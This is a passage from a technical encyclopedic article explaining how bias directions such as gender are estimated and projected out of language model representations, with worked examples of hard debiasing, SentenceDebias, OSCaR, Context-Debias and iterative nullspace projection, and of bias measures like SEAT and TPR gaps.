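# Task-agnostic removal of bias directions from language model representations

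## What bias directions are and what "task-agnostic" means

Task-agnostic removal of bias directions is a family of methods for editing the vectors that a language model computes from text, so that they carry less information about properties such as gender, race or religion. The model turns each word, sentence or longer text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its *representation*. The model's later computations use this vector, as does any classifier built on top of the model. Because the model learns from text that people wrote, its representations also reflect who tends to appear in which context, such as nurses near women's names and surgeons near men's.

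A *protected attribute* is a property that should not influence an output, such as gender in a hiring decision. A *bias direction* is a direction in the vector space along which representations vary with a protected attribute, and several such directions span a *bias subspace*. Task-agnostic methods estimate these directions from general text, such as encyclopedia articles or film reviews, without using anything from the task the model will later perform. They then subtract the directions from the representations. Researchers first tried the idea on word vectors, which are simpler than today's language models.

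### The gender direction in word vectors

A word embedding is a dictionary that assigns one fixed vector to each word, learned from which words occur together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a widely used embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Differences between vectors track relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

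The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" defines a direction in the 300-dimensional space, and one can measure how far any other word's vector extends along it. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. These positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51). They correlated much more strongly (0.81) with the positions in a second embedding, trained on web pages with a different algorithm, so the pattern was not specific to one news corpus.

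A single word pair gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction because its words can have other meanings and uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal use that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she/he, mother/father and Mary/John, and computed the difference vector for each. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One component accounted for most of the variation, and they took it as the gender direction. When one component is not enough, several can be used together to form a subspace.

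*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies this recipe to current language models. It feeds in short contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", averages the model's final-layer vectors over each phrase, takes the differences between the paired averages and keeps the first principal component of those differences.

### Removing a direction by projection

Once a direction is in hand, removing it takes one line of arithmetic. Let $w$ be a vector of length one pointing along the bias direction, and $x$ the representation to correct. The dot product $x \cdot w$ measures how far $x$ extends along $w$, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

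$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the component of $x$ along $w$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $w$ because $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. The subtraction removes most of the vector here, reducing its squared length from 5 to 1. In a space of 300 or 768 dimensions, a single direction usually carries a far smaller share of the squared length, so one can hope to remove it without damaging the rest of the representation.

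For a subspace with mutually orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the correction subtracts each component in turn:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (x \cdot b_j)\, b_j$$

After the operation, any score that depends only on the component along $w$ is zero for every text, so a classifier that relied on that component alone can no longer distinguish between texts. The operation doesn't change components along directions orthogonal to $w$, including any that correlate with the same attribute.

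A weaker variant removes only part of the component. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses it on reward models, which score candidate answers when developers train a language model. The direction is the difference between the average vector of examples that show a bias and the average of examples that do not, and a factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the component to subtract. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the example above would end at $(1.4, 0.2)$, keeping half of its component along $w$.

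### Neutralize and equalize

Bolukbasi and colleagues used this subtraction in a two-step correction now generally known as hard debiasing. The *neutralize* step applies to words whose definitions don't specify a gender, such as "nurse" or "babysit". It removes each word vector's component in the gender subspace and rescales the vector to length one.

The *equalize* step applies to pairs that do differ in gender by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Outside the gender subspace it gives both words the same vector, their average. Inside the subspace it places them at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Write $\mu$ for the average of the pair, $\mu_B$ and $w_B$ for the parts of $\mu$ and of a word $w$ that lie in the subspace, and $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ for the shared remainder. Each word of the pair then becomes

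$$\nu + \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; \frac{w_B - \mu_B}{\lVert w_B - \mu_B \rVert}$$

Subtracting $\mu_B$ matters because "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero in the original embedding, and without the centering they would have become the same vector. After both steps, "babysit" is exactly as far from "grandmother" as from "grandfather". But equalizing also erases distinctions one may want to keep, such as the legal sense of "to grandfather a regulation".

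Somebody has to decide which words count as gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral. They call the choice partly subjective and give "beard" and "rabbi" as difficult cases.

The correction met its own aims. Crowd workers rated 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" as stereotyped before it and 6% after. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely moved. But Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that words still had mostly the same neighbours. When they sorted the corrected vectors of the 1,000 most gender-biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the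 words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, against 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but stayed close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". On their reading, the gender direction measures a word's gender association well but does not determine it. If so, estimating that direction better would not help much, and a method would have to find the other places where the attribute shows up.

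### Task labels and attribute labels

Methods for finding bias directions differ mainly in the data they need. Suppose a recruiter wants a classifier that predicts a person's profession from their biography. The profession is the *task label*, which the classifier is meant to predict. The person's gender is an *attribute label*, which identifies the group the text belongs to. Published methods variously use only the task label, only the attribute label, both or neither.

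*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the directions that classifier uses, and repeats. For the experiments on biographies, they needed gender labels to train these classifiers. They also needed profession labels to train the final predictor and to run each round of removal within a single, randomly chosen profession.

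SentenceDebias, presented in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), needs only attribute labels. It estimates the bias subspace from ordinary sentences and copies of them that differ in one attribute word. It keeps the neutralize step of hard debiasing but drops the equalize step, because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that would need equalizing.

*What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) covers the reverse case, with task labels but no attribute labels. It trains a profession classifier with an added penalty when the predicted probability of a person's true profession varies with the word vector of their name. Names carry information about gender and race, so the penalty acts on both without labels for either. The method uses no projection, and the trained classifier does not take names as input.

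Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, use neither kind of label in the removal step. Their algorithm, AMSAL, uses only the rough proportions of each group in the population, or an unordered list of attribute records not matched to the texts. It alternates between estimating each text's attribute value and finding the directions along which the estimated values and the representations vary together most strongly. It then removes those directions.

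| | Attribute labels | No attribute label for individual texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Task labels** | INLP as fitted to biographies | Penalty based on name vectors |
| **No task labels** | SentenceDebias | AMSAL |

The methods in the bottom row still involve some supervision. SentenceDebias requires no one to annotate sentences, but it starts from an *attribute word list* of matched words, such as he/she, or church/mosque/synagogue for religion. These words determine the labels. Any sentence with "he" in it becomes a male example, and swapping in "she" produces its female partner. Whoever wrote the list has decided which groups exist, which words stand for them, and which words count as equivalents. The word-vector experiment in *Null It Out* had no downstream task, but it also used labels. Ravfogel and colleagues marked 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female according to their position on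 the he−she direction.

Labels from word lists also differ from those an annotator would give. The gender label in a set of biographies refers to the person described, whereas in an encyclopedia sentence labelled by word list it refers to a pronoun or noun, whatever the sentence is about. Shao and colleagues, who tried a word list as a baseline for gender, also remark that one is harder to draw up for age or race.

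AMSAL needs no task labels, but it isn't task-agnostic under the definition used here because it runs on the same representations that the task classifier will receive. When the two genders and the two task answers occur in similar proportions, the algorithm may also match the texts to the task answer instead of gender, and so erase information the classifier needs. Shao and colleagues advise users to check for this, which requires task labels.

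### Task-specific and task-agnostic methods

The usual division of the field into task-specific and task-agnostic methods comes from *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022). Task-specific methods act during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to one job, and they need that job's data to be annotated for the protected attribute. Task-agnostic methods change the general-purpose encoder, the part of the model that produces the representations, and leave users to fine-tune it as they normally would. Projection is one way of doing that. Another, which MABEL uses, is to continue the model's general training on text with balanced gender words.

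INLP shows that the division between task-specific and task-agnostic methods depends more on how people use an algorithm than on the algorithm itself. He and colleagues list INLP as task-specific because Ravfogel and colleagues used it on annotated task data. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) made it task-agnostic without changing the mathematics. They used a word list instead of annotators to sort English Wikipedia sentences into those with a male word, those with a female word and those with neither, then trained INLP's classifiers on the sorted sentences.

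If a task-agnostic method worked, a single correction could serve every later use of the model, from sorting CVs to flagging abusive comments, and nobody would have to collect attribute labels for each use. Such labels are often hard to get. Romanov and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law limits the use of protected attributes in employment and education, even to reduce bias. Projection also takes little compute. Liang and colleagues note that encoders of their time took hundreds of machines several weeks to train, so retraining one whenever somebody found a new bias was impractical.

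A general correction can't use knowledge of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that gender can be unrecoverable from a dataset as a whole but still recoverable among, say, the nurses in it. Their remedy is to train within one profession at a time, which requires knowing the professions. A correction fitted on Wikipedia has no such groups to work within, so one has to measure whether it helps within a profession.

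### Measuring bias in vectors and in decisions

An *intrinsic measure* tests the model's own vectors or word probabilities. An *extrinsic measure* tests the decisions a system makes in some task. He and colleagues attribute the popularity of intrinsic measures to how quickly they can be computed, whereas an extrinsic test requires training and running a classifier. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) applies the distinction to current models, separating internal representations from outputs such as answers and generated text.

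The intrinsic measure that projection papers report most is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, derived it from an older test for word vectors, itself modelled on the implicit association tests that psychologists give to people. It uses four sets of words. $X$ and $Y$ might be male and female first names, $A$ and $B$ career words and family words. The tester slots each word into bland templates such as "This is ___." and computes the sentence vectors. For each name $w$, the association score is its average cosine similarity to the career sentences minus its average similarity to the family sentences:

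$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size compares the two groups of names, in units of the spread across all of them. Write $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ for the average association scores of the two groups, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the scores of all the names together. Then

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

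If male names score 0.06 on average, female names score 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then $d = 1$. A $d$ of zero means no difference between the group averages, and with sets of equal size $d$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, even a tiny difference can produce a large $d$ if all the names score nearly alike.

SEAT results call for some caution, as May and colleagues were the first to point out. They warn that the test can reveal bias but cannot show that a model has none. Their results for BERT, a widely used encoder that Google released in 2018, also looked inconsistent. The association of male and female terms with maths versus art was highly significant ($p = 10^{-5}$), but the association with science versus art, which should be similar, was not ($p = 0.14$). Results also vary with the version of the model. On the test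 of names against career and family, May and colleagues measured an effect size of 0.08 for the large version of BERT, while Liang and colleagues measured 0.477 for the smaller one. Two other intrinsic tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to stereotyped wording than to the alternative.

Much of the extrinsic evidence comes from a single task. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For example, the correct answer is "nurse" for a text that begins "She graduated from Lehigh University" and later mentions patient support and diabetes. They took gender labels from the pronouns in the biographies and acknowledge that treating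 gender as binary is a simplification.

Deleting names and pronouns does not remove all information about gender from a text. In a sample balanced by gender and occupation, a classifier still correctly predicted the subject's gender from the remaining words 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To measure bias in the predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare true positive rates (TPR). For a profession $y$, the TPR of a group is the share of its members in that profession whom the classifier correctly places there. The *TPR gap* is the difference between the groups:

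$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{female}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{male}, Y = y)$$

Here $Y$ is the true profession and $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted one. One of their classifiers correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −0.165. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier got right, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen a male-dominated profession as even more male-dominated.

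With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and Romanov and colleagues condense them into one number, the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{Gap}_{y}^2}$$

where $C$ is the set of professions. Suppose there are three, with gaps of −0.20 for surgeons, +0.10 for nurses and +0.10 for teachers. The plain average is zero, because the errors against women and against men cancel. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3} \approx 0.14$. Squaring also gives large gaps extra weight, which is the reason Romanov and colleagues give for choosing it. For scale, Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.184 for a profession classifier on uncorrected BERT representations.

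The number gives every profession equal weight, so the 1,406 rappers in the dataset affect it as much as the 118,400 professors. The gaps are squared, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and chance differences in small professions push the result above zero even for a classifier with no real gap.

Intrinsic bias scores, which are computed from the representations themselves, do not reliably predict bias in downstream tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this for word vectors across several tasks and languages in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and often found no correlation or a negative one. Later evidence is more mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites weak links in fine-tuned models and stronger ones where users adapt a model by prompting.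 *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an intrinsic score can change while downstream behaviour does not. A SEAT score close to zero after projection is therefore evidence about the geometry of the vectors, and the method's effect on the TPR gap needs a separate test.

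## Estimating a bias subspace from paired sentences

Hard debiasing works directly on a short list of word pairs, but BERT and later encoders compute a new vector for every sentence. Liang and colleagues' SentenceDebias therefore uses such a list to build matched sentences and estimates the bias subspace from them.

### From word pairs to matched sentences

The list has ten pairs for gender, including man/woman, father/mother, himself/herself and John/Mary. It has six triples for religion, such as torah/bible/quran and rabbi/priest/imam. The triples follow *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), which extended hard debiasing of word vectors to attributes with more than two groups.

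The next step is to find sentences in ordinary text that contain a listed word, and to copy each one with the word replaced by its counterpart. In an example from *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), which applied the method to Dutch, "She is the best friend of Obama" becomes "He is the best friend of Obama". Liang and colleagues drew their sentences from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit discussions, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and spoken video reviews. The list pairs "her" only with "his", so a swap turns "I saw her" into "I saw his", and the two sentences differ in grammar as well as gender.

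The encoder turns every sentence into a vector, which for the BERT model they used has 768 numbers. Write $m_i$ and $f_i$ for the male and female versions of sentence $i$, and $\mu_i$ for their average. Subtracting the average from each leaves half the difference between them, once with each sign:

$$m_i - \mu_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_i - f_i), \qquad f_i - \mu_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}(m_i - f_i)$$

Principal component analysis on these centred vectors finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i \left((m_i - f_i) \cdot v\right)^2$, which is the direction along which swapping the word moves the representation most. Each later component maximises the same sum among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones, and the user chooses the number of components, $k$. A centred triple can vary in two independent directions, so religion may need more than one component. The method then subtracts from each new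 sentence's representation its projection onto the $k$ components, as for words.

Estimating a bias subspace from paired sentences assumes that the same subspace works for every sentence, so the difference between "The boy is coding" and "The girl is coding" should point the same way as the difference between "The boys at the playground" and "The girls at the playground". It also assumes that the attribute lies in a linear subspace. *Exploring the Linear Subspace* (2020) tested linearity for word vectors by building a non-linear version of hard debiasing, and found the linear assumption justified. That doesn't settle the question for sentences, where the vector also depends on everything else in the text.

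SentenceDebias omits the equalize step of hard debiasing because nobody can list all the sentence pairs. Liang and colleagues add that subtracting a vector's projection onto the bias subspace already makes the vector orthogonal to that subspace, and so unbiased by their definition. Hard debiasing leaves "grandmother" and "grandfather" with opposite gender components, but SentenceDebias removes the gender component even from "He is my grandfather".

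### Why centring has to happen within each pair

The choice of which average to subtract can change which direction the method removes. Suppose representations have two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for context. The male and female versions of a sentence about football are $(1, 5)$ and $(-1, 5)$, and those of a sentence about cooking are $(1, -5)$ and $(-1, -5)$.

Centring within each pair subtracts $(0, 5)$ from the football sentences and $(0, -5)$ from the cooking sentences, so each pair becomes $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The centred vectors vary only along the gender axis, so that axis is the first principal component. Projecting it out of the original vectors turns both football sentences into $(0, 5)$.

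Centring within each gender gives the opposite result. The male average is $(1, 0)$ and the female average is $(-1, 0)$, and subtracting each from its own group leaves $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$ for both genders. The first component is now the context axis. Projecting it out turns the football sentences into $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which removes the topic but leaves the gender difference intact.

Real sentences are less tidy than this example, but centring them by gender still subtracts the average difference between male and female sentences before the analysis. The leading components then mostly reflect what the sentences are about.

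Liang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which average to subtract. The formula in its main text subtracts the average of all sentences in one class, such as all the male ones. In the pseudocode, the average has the index used elsewhere for the matched sets, which suggests centring within each set. It is therefore unclear from the formulas which average produced the published scores. Only centring within matched sets fits the method's purpose, and it also matches the procedure hard debiasing uses for word pairs, so it is the better choice for reimplementing SentenceDebias.

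### How much the choice of text matters

Across six SEAT tests for gender, the average absolute effect size for BERT was 0.354 before correction. Liang and colleagues reduced it to 0.298 with a subspace estimated from simple templates such as "This is ___.", and to 0.256 with one estimated from natural sentences. The natural sentences did better even though they resemble SEAT's sentences, which are simple templates, less closely. Correcting BERT's word vectors one at a time and averaging them gave 0.861, far worse than no correction.

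Five of the six effects behind the average shrank, but the association of male and female terms with career and family went from 0.108 to −0.437, changing sign and growing fourfold in magnitude. For ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT, the average of the six effects barely changed, from 0.345 before the correction to 0.333 after it. On a separate measure of religious bias, where 1 means no bias, BERT's score rose from 0.035 to 0.379.

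Liang and colleagues ran two further experiments, varying only the sentences. They used copies of BERT that they had already fine-tuned, including one for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and one for deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

The first experiment varied the number of templates, which are natural sentences with a slot for the swapped word. The 13,750 templates from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were divided into five parts of 2,750, and the subspace was estimated from every combination of parts. With more templates, the average SEAT effect fell for the sentiment model. For the question model, it fell at first and then levelled off.

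The second experiment kept the total at 1,080 templates and drew them from one to four of the sources. More sources again gave lower average effects. This is better evidence that variety itself helps, because the number of sentences stayed the same.

Liang and colleagues also report that results varied less between combinations as the number of templates or sources increased, which they interpret as greater stability. Part of this decrease comes from the design. Only one combination contains all five parts, so the spread there must be zero. Any two different sets of four parts share three, which also tends to make their results similar. Independent samples of each size would have been a fairer test.

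In a later implementation of several debiasing methods, Meade and colleagues estimate the SentenceDebias subspace from Wikipedia text alone instead of a mix of sources. If variety matters as much as the second experiment suggests, their version may be somewhat weaker than the original.

### Projecting out "he" minus "she"

An older approach needs no sentence pairs. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, used the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" as the gender direction and removed it from every word's vector. In GloVe, a set of static word vectors, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with one derived from a longer list of gendered pairs, so the two directions are similar but not identical.

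Dev and colleagues measured the effect with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" doesn't specify the driver's gender, so it neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet" or "The woman owns a cabinet", and the right answer for both is "neutral". A model using GloVe vectors instead gave the highest probability to "implies" for the man (0.50) and "contradicts" for the woman (0.65). They generated about two million such pairs from 164 occupations and averaged the probability of "neutral", which would be 1 for an unbiased model.

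With GloVe, removing the direction raised that average from 0.387 to 0.480, while removing a random direction lowered it slightly. Bias was harder to remove from encoders that use context, such as ELMo. ELMo has three layers, and only the first gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In their first attempt, Dev and colleagues estimated a gender direction in each layer, averaging each word's vectors over a million sentences, and projected it out of all three. This raised the score from 0.417 to 0.423, but removing random directions raised it to 0.428. They suspect that random projections damage ELMo's structure and so push its predictions back towards neutral. Any method tested this way therefore needs to be compared with removing random directions.

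Projecting only in the first layer worked much better, raising the score to 0.488. For BERT, the projection was likewise applied only to the input vectors, before any context enters. Applying it only after training on the inference task lowered the score from 0.421 to 0.396. Applying it both during and after that training raised the score to 0.516, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inference questions. Projecting out a random direction gave 0.338, so damage to the model can't explain the gain.

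The method assumes that the later layers will not rebuild from context what was removed from the first layer. This seems to have held reasonably well for gender but not for nationality, where the same treatment of ELMo's first layer lowered neutrality from 0.698 to 0.624, although it had helped with GloVe. Religion showed the same pattern. Dev and colleagues suggest that the later layers may reintroduce these associations, or that the intervention distorts the final vectors. SentenceDebias avoids reintroduction by later layers because it acts on the finished sentence vector, but it leaves the encoder's internal computations unchanged.

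### Sentences that should keep their gender

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SentenceDebias, should correct only sentences that are neutral with respect to the attribute, unlike "she gave birth to me." But it has no equivalent of hard debiasing's list of protected words, so it subtracts the gender component from every sentence.

Checking for gendered words would not solve this. "She is a doctor" contains a gendered word, but a stereotype might still affect a later decision based on that sentence. "My neighbour is pregnant" carries legitimate information about gender without using a gendered word. *Bias Score* identifies the same problem and proposes a score for separating neutral sentences from gendered ones, which could in principle be used to decide where to apply the subtraction.

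The correction can reduce performance on ordinary tasks. A classifier trained on corrected BERT vectors scored 89.1 on film-review sentiment, against 92.7 without the correction, and 55.4 against 57.6 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Liang and colleagues suggest that the correction can leave a pronoun that no longer fits its context, which would hurt grammatical judgements. The sentiment result is harder to interpret because labels in sentiment datasets correlate with gender, so part of the lost accuracy may have come from the association the correction is meant to remove.

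Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) give a clearer case in *OSCaR*. A model using GloVe vectors assigned a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch", but only 16% after they projected out the gender direction. Their alternative keeps the gender direction and changes its relation to one other concept, such as occupation.

OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) uses two directions, each estimated from a short word list. *VERB* (2021), which visualises several of these methods, uses words such as "he", "hers" and "woman" for gender, and "engineer", "banker", "nurse" and "maid" for occupation. OSCaR rotates vectors within the plane spanned by the two directions until the directions are at right angles, and leaves all other coordinates unchanged.

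The amount of rotation depends on where a vector lies. Let $\theta'$ be the angle between gender and occupation, and $\phi$ the angle between gender and the part of a word's vector that lies in the plane. For a word lying between the two directions, the rotation is

$$\theta_x = (90^\circ - \theta')\,\frac{\phi}{\theta'}$$

Suppose gender and occupation are 60° apart. The occupation direction rotates by 30° and ends at 90°. A word halfway between them, at 30°, rotates by 15° and ends at 45°. A word exactly on the gender direction doesn't move. Similar formulas cover the rest of the plane, so that nearby vectors stay close together. In their experiments, Dev and colleagues instead keep the occupation direction fixed and rotate the gender direction, "he" minus "she". A user has to decide which concept to keep fixed.

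With GloVe, OSCaR's rotation preserved more than plain projection did. On pairs such as "The lady bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel", the uncorrected model recognised the implication 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.1% after OSCaR and 86.5% after projection. OSCaR also reduced bias about as much, raising the average neutral probability from 32.1% to 40.0%, while projection raised it to 38.2%.

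With RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, plain projection did not harm legitimate gender inferences. The model recognised 99.7% of them, compared with 98.4% before. The advantage of OSCaR's rotation was that it reduced bias more, with an average neutral probability of 56.6% against 48.9% for projection. However, both methods changed only the input vectors, and fine-tuning then adjusted the whole model, which may have let it recover the information it needed. SentenceDebias edits the final vector, so the encoder has no later layers that could recover lost information. The RoBERTa result is therefore only weak reassurance that SentenceDebias preserves the legitimate gender information in "she gave birth to me".

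OSCaR assumes the user can name the association to break. It needs no data from the downstream task, but a user who chooses occupations is already guessing what the task will be. That choice generalized fairly well in GloVe, where separating gender from occupations also cut gender's association with maths and art from 0.788 to 0.307, close to the 0.282 from full projection.

### Training the encoder towards orthogonality

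Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, retrain the encoder so that its vectors are nearly orthogonal to gender, whereas projection leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Their method, generally known as Context-Debias, uses a list of attribute words that define gender, such as "she" and "he", and a list of target words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". They collected about 53,500 sentences with an attribute word and 34,000 with a target word from a corpus of news commentary.

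Training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, $L = \alpha L_{\text{bias}} + \beta L_{\text{keep}}$, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$. In a given layer, let $v(a)$ be the average vector of attribute word $a$ over all its sentences, and $E(t, x)$ the vector of target word $t$ in sentence $x$. The bias penalty is

$$L_{\text{bias}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a} \left(v(a) \cdot E(t, x)\right)^2$$

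The first penalty is zero when every target word is orthogonal to every attribute word. The second penalty adds up the squared distances between old and new vectors for all words in the attribute sentences. This partly answers the objection about "she gave birth to me", since it penalizes changes to the vectors in sentences with a gendered word.

The bias penalty is stricter than projection. Suppose "she" is $(1, 1)$ and "he" is $(-1, 1)$, where the second coordinate means "is a person". Projecting out their difference removes the first coordinate from "nurse" and keeps the second. The penalty pushes "nurse" to be orthogonal to both words, which is only possible if both coordinates are zero, so it also pushes "nurse" away from the meaning they share. The method therefore assumes that the target words don't need this shared meaning, or that the rest of the training will preserve it.

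*A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) targets two general dimensions of stereotypes, warmth and competence, instead of gender. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (2024) builds swapped sentences much as SentenceDebias does, but trains the encoder to give both versions of a sentence the same vector. It has to train on another task at the same time, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy that objective perfectly by giving every sentence the same vector.

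Kaneko and Bollegala got their best results by applying the penalty to target words in all layers. On the SEAT test of names against career and family, BERT's effect size fell from 1.04 to 0.68. Liang and colleagues had reported a starting effect size of less than half of 1.04 on the same test and the same version of BERT, so the scores in the two papers aren't directly comparable. On inference questions about occupations, the average neutral probability was 82.3% for uncorrected BERT, 85.5% with the "he" minus "she" projection and 87.8% with Context-Debias. When Kaneko and Bollegala replaced the two lists with a random mixture of their words, they got 85.8%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on which words were on which list.

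The drop in performance depended heavily on the model. BERT's average score on five language-understanding tasks fell from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7, and that of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fell from 79.2 to 67.5. Training with the randomly mixed lists lowered the scores of RoBERTa and ALBERT by similar amounts, to 66.5 and 66.7. This suggests that the retraining itself caused most of the loss, and Kaneko and Bollegala likewise suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning.

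## Iterative nullspace projection and its adaptation to unlabeled text

SentenceDebias finds the directions along which representations move most when someone swaps an attribute word. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead finds directions that help a linear classifier predict the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues designed it to reach linear guardedness, where no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

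### The algorithm

A linear classifier for $k$ groups is a matrix $W$ with one row per group. It multiplies a representation $x$ by each row to score each group, and predicts the group with the highest score. The *nullspace* of $W$ is the set of vectors for which $Wx = 0$. All vectors in the nullspace get the same scores, so the classifier can't distinguish them.

INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current representations.
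2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto that classifier's nullspace and apply it to every representation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations. If it beats the constant guess, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Ravfogel and colleagues chose the number of rounds in advance, using 35 for word vectors and 300 for the BERT representations in their biography experiments.

With two groups, one row is enough, so each classifier comes down to a single direction. Write $w_i$ for the unit vector along the direction from round $i$, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The projection in that round is $P_i = I - w_i w_i^\top$, which is the subtraction of $(x \cdot w_i)\,w_i$ written as a matrix. After $m$ rounds, the combined projection is

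$$P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1 = I - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i w_i^\top$$

The second equality requires the directions to be orthogonal. They are, because gradient descent trains a linear classifier by adding multiples of training examples to its weights. If the second classifier starts from zero, its weights are always a weighted sum of training examples. After the first projection, none of those examples has a component along $w_1$, so $w_2$ has none either. The same argument applies to every later round.

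The proof assumes a convex loss and weights that start at zero, but the published code doesn't depend on either condition. It adds up the matrices that project onto each classifier's row space and then projects onto the nullspace of the sum, which contains exactly the vectors that lie in every classifier's nullspace. This also avoids the rounding errors that build up from multiplying many matrices.

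Ravfogel and colleagues also bound the damage from a single round. For any two vectors $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\, \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert P_i x - P_i x' \rVert \,\bigr| \le | x \cdot w_i - x' \cdot w_i |$$

Two words whose vectors have the same component along $w_i$ therefore stay the same distance apart. The bound applies to a single round, and changes can add up over dozens of rounds.

### Two rounds by hand

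Suppose six sentences, three about men and three about women, have these three-dimensional representations:

| Sentence | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male A | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Male B | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Male C | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Female D | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Female E | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
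| Female F | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. At the start, the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly, and $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$. Projecting out $w_1$ sets the first coordinate to zero.

The second coordinate still carries information about gender, because it is positive for two of the three men and negative for two of the three women. The next classifier has the weight vector $w_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and classifies four of the six sentences correctly, or 67%. One round was not enough because the first classifier did not use the second coordinate, so the first projection left it unchanged.

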